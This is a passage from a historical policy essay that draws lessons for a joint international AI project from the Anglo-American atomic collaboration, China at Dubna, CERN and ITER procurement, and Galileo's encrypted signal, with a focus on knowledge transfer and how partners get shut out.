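The compartments limited the damage. A disloyal clerk or pipefitter at Oak Ridge knew little of use to Soviet intelligence, which seems to have ignored most such people. But compartments also made it easier for Moscow to identify useful sources, because the few hundred people with broad knowledge were mainly well-known scientists. Soviet officers in Canada sought out Nunn May because they knew he was both a Communist and a leading physicist. A joint AI project that gave only fifty people access to its weights would have fewer people to watch, but each would be a more valuable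 target for foreign intelligence.

### The McMahon Act

Britain lost its access for reasons that had little to do with Fuchs. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries decided to end it. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum that called for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department paper by Arneson, describes how this cooperation soon broke down.

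Britain had decided to build large reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, argued that Britain had given up its atomic projects at home during the war and was now entitled to the information. Truman replied that the memorandum covered only basic science. He said that nobody had told him it meant sharing plant designs, and that he had not signed it with that understanding.

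Congress then settled the matter with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The McMahon Act, as it became known after the senator who sponsored it, kept information about making atomic weapons and their materials from every foreign country, including wartime partners. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, which was still secret, and McMahon later said that they would have acted differently if they had. The citation in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) indicates that Britain published the agreement only in 1954.

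Washington did not suspect Fuchs for another three years. Nunn May had confessed in February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, and his case cannot have helped Britain. But Truman and Attlee were already arguing about the plants, and the Act excluded Canada as well. Britain would probably have lost its access even if everyone in its mission had been loyal.

The Act applied to people still working at Los Alamos. According to Piccolo, members of the British mission could no longer read reports they had written. The last of them, Ernest Titterton, left on 12 April 1947.

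### What Britain could do about it

Britain first protested through the Combined Policy Committee. The American members replied that any new agreement would have to be publicly registered with the United Nations under Article 102 of its Charter, which could upset negotiations there on international control. They also questioned whether the United States should help build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. The committee could not agree and sent the dispute back to the governments.

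Article 102 of the UN Charter would also matter to a secret AI project, because a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice. Partners who kept their agreement secret would therefore give up one of the few courts that might hear a complaint.

Britain could not do much by withdrawing its scientists either. By 1946 the project no longer needed them, since the bombs existed and their American colleagues knew how to make more. Even during the war, Rotblat's departure had little effect. He left Los Alamos in late 1944, after concluding that Germany would not get the bomb. The mission might have had more influence if it had threatened to leave as a group in early 1944, but leaving would have delayed a weapon that Britain badly wanted.

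Because of the mission, British scientists could at least tell their government what remained secret and how much Britain was losing without it. This helped Attlee ask for the right things, but he could not make Truman provide them.

Uranium ore gave Britain more leverage. The two countries had bought ore jointly since 1944, and in July 1946 they agreed to split new supplies equally for the time being. Britain could not yet use its half, and the Americans were running short. In November 1947 the United States reopened negotiations, mainly to obtain the British stockpile and more of the Belgian Congo's ore.

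The resulting agreement of January 1948, known as the *modus vivendi*, gave the United States most of the ore. Britain got rather little in return, even though the Americans needed the ore. The agreement provided for exchanges in nine areas, as far as each country's law permitted, and Arneson concedes that the 1946 Act made the United States more restrictive in practice than Britain would have liked.

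The *modus vivendi* also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. The United States had respected that right once, in July 1945, when Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Nobody knows what would have happened if Britain had refused, but the United States controlled the bombs and the aircraft, and no British official could have physically blocked their use.

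### What the scientists took home, and how cooperation returned

British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own atomic bomb and put Penney in charge of its design. Britain tested it off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. Like the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, it used explosives to compress plutonium. Penney had worked on explosives and blast effects at Los Alamos, and he and his former colleagues could use what they remembered even when they could not see their old papers. Fakley, a defence official, believes the British programme would have taken a very different course without the wartime collaboration.

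The British still needed nearly six years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union, which had no official place in the Manhattan Project, tested its bomb three years before Britain did. Its programme was also much larger, with some 63,000 people working in its uranium mines. Another 45,000 workers and an unknown number of prisoners built its first production reactor. Britain gained valuable knowledge from having scientists inside the Manhattan Project, but the effort each country made afterwards seems to have mattered more.

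France gained from the joint effort without being a party to it. French scientists had escaped to Britain in 1940 and then joined the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, whose first director, Hans von Halban, was one of them. In July 1944 some of them secretly told General Charles de Gaulle about the bomb while he was visiting Ottawa. That November Halban met his former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in newly liberated Paris. Groves was furious, because Britain had promised in the Quebec Agreement to tell no third party without American consent. But the French scientists felt they owed something to France too, and some had made arrangements with Britain before that agreement.

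Several members of the Montreal group went home to join the new French atomic energy commission. Lew Kowarski, who had supervised the building of Canada's first reactor, helped to build France's, which started in December 1948. Bertrand Goldschmidt had learned to separate plutonium in Chicago, and his team extracted the first French sample in 1949. France did not test a bomb until 1960, but these scientists had given its programme a start. They were neither spies nor members of a French mission, and neither Washington nor London could easily stop them from going home.

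After Fuchs's arrest, Britain introduced "positive vetting", in which investigators inquire into a person's life instead of only searching existing files for anything against him. Kassimeris and Price describe this partly as an effort to prove to Washington that Britain was serious about security. MI5 also kept several of Fuchs's friends and colleagues under surveillance for years, and the suspicion damaged some of their careers.

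Better vetting was probably necessary for the Americans to share secrets again, but it was not enough. Britain successfully tested hydrogen bomb designs in November 1957 and April 1958, soon after the Soviet Union alarmed Washington by launching the first satellite. Congress then amended the law, and in July 1958 the two countries signed an agreement to exchange nuclear weapon information. According to Fakley, when their scientists compared their work, they found that they had made remarkably similar progress in the years apart.

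Britain regained its access by building most of what the Americans had refused to share. A junior partner in a joint AI project might not be able to do the same. Under William MacAskill's plan, for example, members would promise not to train their own frontier models for AI research, so a partner that the United States shut out would have to start far behind, relying on what its returning staff could remember.

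## What knowledge goes home: Chinese scientists at Dubna, 1956 to 1965

The British scientists who returned from Los Alamos could help their own country build an atomic bomb because they had already worked on one. It is harder to tell what scientists take home from a laboratory that does open research. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, is a useful case. China sent scientists there from 1956, tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and left the institute in 1965.

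### From secret site to international institute

The Soviet Union began building at Dubna in 1946 as part of its atomic project, partly with prison labour. According to JINR, the authorities called the place the Hydrotechnical Laboratory to hide its purpose. By 1955 it had one working particle accelerator, and a second, which would be the world's most powerful for several years, was nearly ready. That August, Soviet physicists at a United Nations conference in Geneva heard about the plans for CERN. They proposed a socialist equivalent, and their government agreed to declassify both accelerators for it (da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, 2024, *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*).

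Eleven countries signed the founding agreement in March 1956: the Soviet Union, China, Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia, North Korea, Poland and Romania. North Vietnam joined later. The Soviet Union handed over two existing laboratories and paid 47% of the budget. China paid 20%, at its own request, and the others paid between 1% and 7% each. According to *Between past and future* (2025), a history in the institute's own newspaper, *Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress*, the organisers had put China down for 10%, but its representatives said this was too little for a great power.

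By the end of 1957, 104 foreign specialists had come to Dubna, according to the newspaper's *JINR issues results* (2025). The site opened gradually. Heinz Pose, a German physicist who had worked on the Soviet atomic project, had been at one of the laboratories since 1955, but the authorities at first hid his presence even from other Germans who came to meetings there.

### Forty thousand photographs

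Wang Ganchang, already one of China's leading physicists, went to Dubna in April 1956 and led the group that worked with bubble chambers. A bubble chamber is a vessel of liquid kept close to boiling, in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. The group's chamber held 24 litres of propane. The physicists fired pions, which are short-lived particles, into it from the new accelerator and photographed their collisions with hydrogen and carbon nuclei. People then had to search more than 40,000 photographs by eye.

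On a Sunday shift early in 1960, a Soviet member of the group, Anatoly Kuznetsov, noticed a picture that colleagues had already looked at and passed over. One of the tracks had a sharp kink, and a separate burst of tracks pointed back to it. This suggested that a charged particle had decayed at the kink into another charged particle and an uncharged one, which left no track before it hit a nucleus and produced the burst. The momentum of the burst particles ruled out a neutron but was consistent with an antineutron, which annihilates when it meets ordinary matter. In that case the original particle was an antisigma-minus hyperon, a previously unseen antimatter counterpart of one of the proton's heavier relatives.

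The whole group spent almost two months checking the measurements before Kuznetsov took the paper to Moscow on 24 March. *Under the sign of antisigma-minus-hyperon* (2026), in the same newspaper, reports that of 40,000 pictures, only this one showed the new particle. The official certificate of discovery names thirteen people: six from the Soviet Union, three from China, and one each from Czechoslovakia, North Korea, North Vietnam and Romania.

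The group seems to have got on well. *Era, people, discovery* (2025), the newspaper's report of an anniversary seminar, describes how Evgenia Kladnitskaya, a Soviet physicist, helped her Vietnamese colleague Nguyen Dinh Tu to learn Russian. She and two other Soviet members later visited Wang. These are fond memories from an institute celebrating its own past, but the friendships lasted through years of hostility between Moscow and Beijing, which is good evidence that they were real.

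Nguyen arrived as a 27-year-old hydraulic engineer and admitted he was new to nuclear physics. Within about two and a half years he was a co-author of the discovery. The same small chamber also provided material for 24 dissertations. Anyone could read about the hyperon in a journal, but that would not have turned a hydraulic engineer into a particle physicist. Member states that sent people to Dubna got researchers who could build a detector, recognise an odd event and check whether it was real.

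Zhou Guangzhao, one of the Chinese theorists at Dubna, worked on the partial conservation of the axial current, a rule that connects pions with the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. *Chinese Scientists in Dubna (1956-1965)* (Liu, Wang and Zhemchugov, 2021) lists both the proof of this rule and the hyperon discovery among the main Chinese achievements at the institute, though neither contains information on how to build a bomb.

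### How much Dubna contributed to the Chinese bomb

Wang left Dubna on 22 December 1960 and joined China's atomic bomb project, according to JINR's *Remembering Founders* (2022). China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Zhou also worked on nuclear weapons after he returned. Liu and colleagues conclude that training at Dubna turned the Chinese scientists into "a new force in China's nuclear industry" and helped China develop nuclear weapons, particle theory and accelerators. Alexey Zhemchugov, one of the three authors, holds a senior post at JINR, which may make him more inclined to give the institute credit, though an institute devoted to peaceful research might prefer to play down a link with weapons.

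The order of events alone shows very little. Wang Ganchang was 48 when he arrived at Dubna and had earned his doctorate in Berlin under Lise Meitner, one of the founders of nuclear physics. In 1952 the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent him to the front in Korea with a Geiger counter, because the army suspected that the Americans were firing atomic shells. He found no extra radioactivity. He was by then second in command of the academy's institute for nuclear physics, and he later ran a cosmic-ray research centre in the mountains of Yunnan. The historian Zuoyue Wang (2010), in *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*, describes the Korean mission as an early step in the turn of Chinese physics towards nuclear weapons.

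If he had stayed in Beijing, he would probably have joined China's bomb project anyway, perhaps sooner. Dubna kept one of the country's best physicists away from that project for more than four years. His time there was a net gain for the bomb only if what he learned about detectors and large teams outweighed his absence.

Other leaders of the Chinese programme had trained in the West. Qian Sanqiang, who directed the academy's institute, had worked in the Paris laboratories of Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Several of his senior colleagues had studied in Britain in the 1940s. Before Dubna existed, these people already had the experience to run a nuclear programme, but there were too few of them to staff one.

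China had also decided to build a bomb before Dubna existed. A history in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *举国体制攻坚重大科研任务*, dates the decision to a meeting of the party leadership on 15 January 1955, fourteen months before the agreement on JINR. That April, the Soviet Union agreed to supply China with a 7,000-kilowatt experimental reactor and a 1.2-metre cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Qian led a group of trainees to the Soviet Union that autumn. *Soviet Aid and the Construction of the Lanzhou Cyclotron* covers Soviet help with another accelerator.

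The 1955 agreement covered only peaceful uses, but a reactor at home gave Chinese engineers daily practice with uranium fuel and chain reactions. Dubna's accelerators could not provide that practice, and its first reactor started up only in the summer of 1960, a few months before Wang left. In 1957 the Soviet Union also promised China a sample atomic bomb with technical data, but it refused to deliver the bomb in 1959 and called its advisers home in 1960. Although this aid was never completed, it dealt directly with weapons, unlike the work at Dubna.

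China then had to finish the bomb by itself. Zuoyue Wang writes that all of Wang Ganchang's institute and most of the country's leading physicists devoted themselves to it. They needed uranium, factories to process it and carefully shaped explosives, none of which a bubble chamber group could supply.

Dubna's contribution to the Chinese bomb was therefore probably real but modest, and it probably came more from younger people like Zhou than from Wang. Zhou was about 31 when he went home, and his ability to carry out a long and difficult calculation was useful for weapons work even though the theory he had worked on was not. To measure the contribution, we would have to compare the people who returned from Dubna with colleagues of the same age who had never left China. Without that comparison, any estimate of the months or years saved, like those made for Klaus Fuchs, would be a guess.

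The effect on Chinese particle physics is much clearer. JINR's *Historical and scientific seminar on participation of China in Institute's work* states that most of the specialists who shaped Chinese high-energy physics between 1970 and 1990 gained experience at the institute. JINR again has a stake in saying so, but the claim is easy to believe because these specialists went on to do the same kind of work at home.

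A joint AI project that tried to separate harmless research from dangerous research would have a similar problem. It could protect its model weights and training methods by keeping them from visiting safety researchers. But a researcher who spends three years testing large models becomes better at working with them, and her government can later ask her to help train one. Her government would need chips, just as China needed its reactor and national programme to make use of its returning physicists. The skills for harmless and dangerous research may also be closer in AI than they were in physics, since people often use much the same tools to test and train models.

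### Who ran the institute

On paper, JINR had an international leadership. Its first director, the Soviet physicist Dmitry Blokhintsev, had a Polish and a Czechoslovak vice-director. Wang later became a vice-director. JINR (2026) dates his election to 1959, although its earlier biography dates his term from 1958. Member states had seats on a Scientific Council, where foreigners were free to criticise. The Polish physicist Leopold Infeld did so after every talk at the first session.

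Soviet citizens held most of the posts with direct control over the machines and the staff. Blokhintsev remained director until 1965, and the administrative director and the directors of all five early laboratories were also Soviet. A dispute in 1956 shows that the Communist Party chose them. Mikhail Meshcheryakov, who had supervised the building of the first accelerator, had quarrelled with the Italian-born physicist Bruno Pontecorvo. Blokhintsev lacked the power to settle the matter, so he took it to a secretary of the Party's Central Committee. The secretary replied that a man who could not get on with a foreigner had no business at an international institute.

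That summer, party members at the laboratory attacked Meshcheryakov at a meeting they held. One of them, Alexei Tyapkin, said many years later that everything had been decided in advance. The final decision came from Moscow in early September. When Blokhintsev presented the candidates for laboratory director to the Scientific Council, he said that the Soviet side was withdrawing Meshcheryakov and named Meshcheryakov's deputy instead.

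The party was protecting a foreign-born scientist from his boss. But the member states learned of the choice only after one member's ruling party had made it. If they had thought that the council would choose laboratory directors on merit, the party was steering the institute in a way they had not agreed to. But they may have expected such steering, because the Soviet Union had provided the institute's buildings and machines and almost half its money.

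Histories of the institute describe no occasion on which Wang or any other Chinese employee stopped the Soviet side from doing something it wanted. This is weak evidence, because JINR's own newspaper is unlikely to report old quarrels with a country that JINR now works with again. Still, it is hard to see what leverage Wang could have used. He had authority over a research group and the respect of his colleagues, but he did not control the accelerator, the payroll or the town. If he had resigned in protest, the institute would have lost a fine physicist but continued its work.

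The Soviet Union also had little to seize at Dubna, since the machines were on its territory and already run by its citizens, and the results were going into journals. Dubna is therefore a poor test of whether foreign staff can prevent a takeover. As in NATO's senior commands, a foreigner who held one of the institute's highest titles had little power over the state that supplied the machines.

### China votes no and leaves

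Liu and colleagues write that political tension hampered the Chinese scientists' work as relations between Moscow and Beijing broke down. The open break came at a meeting on 7 and 8 June 1965, where the member governments' representatives discussed the research plan for 1966 to 1970 and changes to the institute's organisation.

JINR's *Notice of the Members of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (1965) records that China's representative voted against resolutions at the meeting. The English translation does not make clear which ones, but it lists eleven delegations and mentions ten votes, so China most likely opposed every resolution and lost each vote ten to one. The representative then announced that China would leave on 1 July.

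These votes came from a government delegate, not from the Chinese staff, and they did not limit Soviet control either. China was the second-largest contributor, paying 20% of the budget, but this did not give it a veto. Most of the other governments represented depended far more on Moscow than on Beijing. Adding nationalities to a council or a staff does little to balance a strong member if most of the newcomers are its allies.

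The institute's charter required at least three months' written notice before the end of the financial year, and a departure took effect only when that year ended. China gave about three weeks' notice. Nobody could make it stay, since its scientists could go home.

China found it harder to get its money back. In March 1966 its finance ministry asked the Soviet one to return what China had paid towards the institute's buildings and equipment. The charter provided for compensation to a departing member in proportion to its share of capital spending, but the institute's Finance Committee was to decide the amount. In a reply approved by the Politburo, the USSR Ministry of Finance (1966) therefore called the request "unauthorized", because the matter belonged to an international organisation and not to the Soviet government. China would have to take its claim to a committee of an institute it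 had already left, in the country it had quarrelled with.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the withdrawal affected both the institute and Chinese science. JINR recovered, and it kept the accelerators that China had helped to pay for. By 1976 it had more than 6,000 staff and eleven member states, now including Cuba, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Dubna*.

China's trained scientists were the only part of its investment it did not have to ask anyone to return. In a joint AI project, a member that left after a quarrel would likewise keep its people's skills but could easily lose its share of the computing centre. It would be in a stronger position to recover that share if the founding agreement set a formula for refunds and let an arbitrator outside the host country apply it.

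## What members learned from CERN and ITER

When China left Dubna, it kept its trained physicists but had trouble recovering its money. People also return home from CERN and ITER with new skills. Companies learn to make new things through their contracts with both bodies, and the treaties give members rights to the results. These gains make capture less harmful, because a member that can do the work at home has less to lose if another member takes over the joint body.

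### People and papers from CERN

A state can get CERN's results without being a member, since CERN does no military work and publishes what it finds. Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities*, counted about 160,000 papers, reports and other outputs from CERN's research between 1989 and 2024. Most are free to read, even for Russia, whose cooperation with CERN ended in 2024. As at Dubna, members gain more from the practical experience that papers leave out.

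CERN trained more than 13,000 university students between 2017 and 2024. Its alumni network includes over 7,800 people who have left CERN. About a quarter of the network works in education or research, and almost as many work in computing. In a 2025 survey, 95% of the alumni who responded said CERN had helped their careers, and those who compared their pay with that of similar people estimated that they earned about 4% more on average. But only 982 of the 10,394 people who received the survey replied, and satisfied people may have been more likely to do so.

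These figures show which industries alumni work in, but not whether their home countries benefit. If a Portuguese engineer leaves CERN for a bank in Zurich, she may earn more, but Portugal gains little. Countries benefit more reliably from sending visiting users, because their home institutes employ them throughout and usually expect them back.

### How CERN spreads its contracts

CERN spent 633 million Swiss francs on purchases in 2025, and its members care where the money goes. For each member, CERN calculates an industrial return coefficient, which is the country's share of CERN's spending divided by its share of budget contributions, both over the previous four years. A country that pays 10% of the budget and wins 6% of the spending has a coefficient of 0.6. According to CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025*, the calculation for supply contracts leaves out utilities, long-running on-site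 services, purchases made with outside money and orders below 2,000 francs.

A country is well balanced if its return is 1.0 or above, and very poorly balanced if it is below 0.4. *Doing business with CERN* (Pierlot, 2022) describes an "alignment rule" that helps bidders from countries below 1.0. Suppose a company in a well-balanced country bids 1 million francs and one in a poorly balanced country bids 1.15 million. Because the gap is no more than 20%, CERN may let the second company cut its price to 1 million and take the contract. CERN can also limit a tender to the 12 countries with the lowest returns. One such list included Sweden at 0.36 and Britain at 0.50.

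By the end of 2025, 11 members were well balanced, and only Norway and Israel had coefficients below 0.4. That is a reasonable result for a rule about money, but the coefficient doesn't measure learning, because a franc spent on steel shelving counts as much as one spent on a new kind of magnet.

Not all of a contract's value stays in the country that wins it, either. The Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO, 2025) found that 98% of CERN's contracts between 1999 and 2024 went to members, associates and observers, but 13% of the economic value they created arose in non-member countries, especially China. Much of that value could have come from ordinary materials and parts, so it doesn't show that Chinese companies were learning to build accelerators.

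### Whether the contracts taught the firms

Early studies of what suppliers gained from CERN, beginning with Schmied's in the 1970s, relied on asking the suppliers themselves. In 1984 Bianchi-Streit and colleagues reported interviews with 160 of the 519 companies that had supplied high-tech components. These companies reported about three francs in extra sales and savings for each franc they had received from CERN. Castelnovo, Florio and colleagues summarise this work in *The economic impact of technological procurement for large-scale research infrastructures* and criticise it for depending on managers' judgement and on who chose to respond. Managers can only guess how many of their later sales they owe to CERN, and they may overestimate if they hope for another order.

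Autio and colleagues surveyed 154 CERN suppliers in 2003, covering around half of CERN's purchasing budget for 1997 to 2001. They found that 38% had designed new products because of their work for CERN, and fewer than half, 44%, said they had learned something technological. *Towards the European strategy for particle physics*, a briefing book for the field, extrapolates the results to all 629 suppliers, which gives some 500 new products and 1,900 new customers. This estimate assumes that the companies that did not answer benefited as much as those that did.

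Castelnovo and colleagues used company accounts and patent records instead of opinions. They started with 1,296 companies that had received orders of more than 10,000 francs for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator, and found adequate accounts for 365 of them. They compared each company's performance before and after its first order, allowing for its size and for economic conditions in its country. They used companies that had not yet received an order as a comparison group.

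After their first order from CERN, companies invested more in intangible assets, a category that includes research, and filed more patents. Their sales per employee and profits also improved, though the rise in operating profit was clear only among companies whose first order was for high-tech goods. Castelnovo and colleagues think learning was important, because CERN's prestige alone should also have raised profits at companies selling it ordinary goods such as cable. They accept that a reputation for handling CERN's hardest jobs may also have attracted customers.

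The study's method controls for any advantage that a company had throughout the period, such as consistently good management, but not for one that appeared just before the order. A company that had recently hired twenty good engineers would be more likely to win CERN's business, and would probably have grown without it. The sample also leaves out firms that may have gone bankrupt and all the Swiss suppliers, which made up 30% of the original list but do not have to publish accounts. More than half of the companies in the sample were French.

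Rosemberg and colleagues addressed part of this problem by comparing 815 new CERN suppliers with companies that had not worked for CERN, matched on country, industry, type and size in the year before the first order. The suppliers' turnover grew 14% more than the comparison group's, their employment 13% more and their stock of patents 15% more. Intangible assets rose within a year, and patents rose after about four years. One would expect that order if the companies were learning from the work.

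But two companies of the same size in the same industry can differ greatly in skill, and CERN has to reject those that can't do the job. *Procurement in Big Science Centres* found that technological factors strongly affected which registered companies received orders, as did the rules on fair returns and a bias towards home countries. Centro Rossi-Doria's *Gauging the economic impact of CERN technological procurement* (2017) likewise reports that companies with more sophisticated products were more likely to become suppliers. It describes a fairer comparison, with potential suppliers that had at least shown interest in the work, which also showed a benefit.

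Researchers could use the alignment rule to better estimate how much companies learn from CERN contracts. They could compare companies that won a contract only because the rule let them lower their price with the companies that would otherwise have won it. Chance and geography would explain more of the difference between the two groups, and ability would explain less. Without such a test, it seems likely that CERN's demanding contracts teach companies something, but that the published figures overstate how much.

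The companies also keep much of what they learn. *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016) reports that CERN almost never patents its own inventions and allows suppliers to patent what they develop for it. An Italian company can therefore own a patent on something that all the members helped to pay for. This causes little trouble at CERN, where nobody is trying to monopolise the accelerator market. In a joint AI project, contractors with the same freedom could own methods that the other partners would need to continue the work alone.

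### Why ITER's members build the parts themselves

ITER's members supply most of the machine as finished parts, although it would probably have been cheaper for ITER to collect money and buy each part from the best bidder. ITER Organization's *ITER Members* explains that this prepares each member's science and industry for the step after ITER. The members hope to build fusion power plants eventually, and none wants to depend on foreign know-how to make the magnets.

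ITER's members have paid to learn some of the same things several times. Six of the seven made superconductor for the same set of large magnets. Europe and Japan both built the magnets' coils, and Europe and Korea both made sections of the steel vessel that will hold the plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place. Each factory needed its own tools and tests, and the manufacturers each made their own mistakes. The parts also have to fit together, and in 2022 ITER found that the Korean vessel sections didn't match the design at the edges where they were to be joined. Repairs delayed assembly.

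ITER credits each member with an agreed value for each part it supplies, whatever the part actually costs. If an inexperienced factory has to make a component twice, its own government pays the extra cost. This is a sensible way to divide the cost of learning, but it makes the machine's full price very hard to know.

The intellectual property rules in the ITER Agreement also spread knowledge. A member, or the company or laboratory working for it, normally owns what it invents for ITER. The owner must let the other members use the invention free of charge in publicly funded fusion research, and must offer them a licence for commercial fusion use on terms no worse than it gives anyone else. If a Japanese company found a better way to wind a coil for ITER, a Korean government laboratory could use the method in its fusion experiments free of charge, but a Korean company building fusion power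 plants would have to pay.

The rules give weaker access to what a company knew beforehand, particularly its trade secrets. A member may also want to make a part itself even when it is licensed to copy someone else's, because a licence does not supply technicians who have learned from winding coils and discarding the failed ones.

### What China gained

At the end of 2025, China had 9.2% of ITER's staff, nearly matching its share of the in-kind contributions. Korea had 6.7% of the staff, India 1.7% and Europe 62.6%, according to the ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026). Europe's share was down from 64% a year earlier (ITER Organization, 2025). ITER has been trying to recruit more widely, and 69% of its new staff in 2025 came from outside the European Union.

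Turnover among China's 100 staff at ITER was only about 3% in 2025. At that rate, most of them would not bring their experience home for a long time. China has probably learned more from making components, because that work takes place in Chinese factories and the people who do it stay there. These components include the magnet supports, the feeders that supply the magnets with power and cooling, and the smaller coils that correct errors in the magnetic field.

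Much of this work went to the Institute of Plasma Physics in Hefei. Under a contract with the European agency, the institute also built one of the large ring-shaped magnets that Europe had to supply to ITER. In 2019 a consortium led by a Chinese company won a contract to assemble the core of the machine in France. This may be the most useful experience, because Chinese engineers can learn how all the members' parts fit together, which they couldn't learn by making one component at home.

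However, China could already build fusion machines before it signed the ITER Agreement. The Hefei institute's EAST is a ring-shaped tokamak with superconducting magnets, like ITER, and it started up in September 2006, two months before the signing. China was in a similar position to Wang Ganchang, who was already a leading physicist when he went to Dubna. ITER gave an experienced institute the chance to work on much larger parts, to standards that foreign inspectors would check.

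China has continued to build its own tokamaks. In January 2025, EAST held a high-performance plasma for 1,066 seconds. Another large tokamak, HL-3, has operated in Chengdu since 2020. The next, BEST, is under construction in Hefei and is planned for completion in 2027. Its designers want it to burn deuterium and tritium, the fuels most likely to power a reactor, and to produce more fusion energy than the heating it receives. ITER does not plan to use that fuel mixture until 2039. BEST is far smaller than ITER, and its schedule may slip as ITER's has, but China could have results from a burning plasma years before its ITER partners do.

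It is hard to say how much sooner BEST will be ready because of ITER. The same institute worked on both, so some of the skill must have carried over. But China has also spent heavily on fusion at home and might have built the large magnets for its own machines even without ITER.

### Korea and India

Korea had also started early. Its superconducting tokamak, KSTAR, began operating in 2008 after a decade of construction and uses the same niobium-tin superconductor as ITER's largest magnets. Korea made sections of ITER's vessel and the tools for pre-assembling ITER's largest components. Korean engineers who return from France can work on KSTAR, which has held a plasma at 100 million degrees for 48 seconds.

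India contributes the same amount but seems to have gained less from it. It built the cryostat, a steel vacuum chamber 30 metres high and 30 metres across that surrounds the whole machine. According to Down To Earth's *The world’s powerful device being built in France reaches an important milestone*, a government institute designed it and the Indian company L&T manufactured it. This was a considerable feat of heavy engineering, but it taught India more about welding very large objects accurately than about superconducting magnets or controlling a plasma.

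India is well placed to bring knowledge home from ITER because most of its people there are project associates, who are still employed by their home institutes. Its ITER staff fell from about 24 to 19 during 2025, but it also had 152 associates. Of the 219 associates from all members, 174 worked on construction, so at least 107 of the Indians did. But India's national tokamak is much smaller than EAST or KSTAR, and the country has nothing like BEST under construction. It could end up with many experienced engineers and no machine of its own on which they can use most of what they know.

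### A fallback for the strongest partners

If France and its European partners took ITER for themselves, China would lose its share of an expensive machine but could carry on with its own machine. Korea could do the same, but more slowly. India would lose most of its access to large-scale fusion research. China therefore has a better bargaining position than India, even though the two have contributed equally. The other members have to offer China terms that it prefers to working alone.

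The same skills would let China leave and compete. Under the ITER Agreement, any member except the host can withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years, a condition met by late 2017. A member that leaves keeps the rights it has already acquired but must still pay its share of construction. China has stayed, perhaps because it still expects to learn from a machine of ITER's size and would save little by leaving, since it would owe its construction share anyway.

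ITER's members have had two decades to use what they learned to build their own machines. A partner locked out of a joint AI project might have only months before whoever had seized it was too far ahead to catch. The partner would need people who had already trained a large model, and chips ready for them to use. William MacAskill's plan would largely rule out the kind of domestic programme that made ITER useful to China and Korea.

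The founders of an AI project could instead let each partner keep a smaller training programme at home and rotate its people through the central team. They could also give each partner a varied share of the work, since a partner that only tested models would learn just that part of the job very well, as India did with its cryostat. But each of these home programmes could become the start of a rival project. The partner with the most chips and researchers of its own would be the quickest to use what it had learned, so training everyone equally could still leave the weakest partners exposed.

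## Whether a stronger bloc can shut partners out: China and Britain in Galileo

A partner that learns to do the work at home can still lose access to what it helped build. China and Britain both took part in Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, and both ended up outside it. China joined as a foreign partner in 2003 but never gained access to the secure signal. Britain was an EU member, and a company there was developing the signal's encryption when the EU began to shut the country out in 2018.

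### The signal for governments

Each Galileo satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long signals from several satellites take to arrive and uses those times to calculate its distance from each one. The signals travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so even a tiny error in a satellite's clock makes the receiver's calculated position less accurate. The European Commission funds and manages the system, and the European Space Agency (ESA), a separate body, leads the design. Anyone can use the Open Service, which began in 2016 and has more than five billion smartphone users, according to ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026).

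The Public Regulated Service (PRS) is an encrypted signal for government-authorised users, such as emergency services and armed forces. RUSI's *Brexit in Space* describes its protection against jamming, which drowns out a signal, and spoofing, which misleads receivers with a false one.

The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2011) gives every member state unlimited use of the PRS worldwide. Galileo's security centre issues the encryption keys to an authority in each country that uses the service, and that authority distributes them to approved users. Companies need authorisation from Galileo's security board to make receivers or security modules, the components that protect the keys and decrypt the signal. These controls exist partly because a breach by one user could harm others. For example, an enemy who understood a French security module might also be able to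 attack Polish receivers.

The keys also make it easy to exclude a country. The EU can stop issuing keys to it without having to seize a satellite or expel anyone from a control room. A joint AI project could exclude a member just as easily if members could use its model only through the project's own servers.

### China's partnership

China wanted to stop depending on GPS, the American system. It had launched two navigation satellites of its own in 2000, but they served only China and the surrounding region. 1001rss' *From reusable rockets to deep-sea dives* reports that China agreed to join Galileo in 2003 and pledged €230 million. It is unclear how much of this China paid. Chinese companies worked mainly on civilian applications, and the partnership did not include the PRS.

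The EU had wanted private companies to build and run much of Galileo under a concession, which made a paying partner attractive. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* describes how disagreements among the companies then led to a crisis in the project. In 2007 the EU decided to fund all of Galileo publicly, so it needed China's money much less.

China also lacked a secure place in the programme's management. *Compass Chinese satnav or Galileo bluff* (2006) suggested giving China rights under Galileo's new Supervisory Authority, so that it would have less need for a rival system. The EU did not do this, and China went ahead with its rival system, then called Compass in English and now BeiDou.

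China planned to broadcast some BeiDou signals on the frequencies of the PRS. If two systems share a frequency, neither owner can easily jam the other's signal without also jamming its own. Europe had earlier tried the same tactic against the American military signal and then given it up. By giving it up, Europe accepted that the United States could jam Galileo and go on using GPS, according to SpaceNews. SpaceNews also reported that several European officials suspected China was using the overlap to bargain for access to the PRS.

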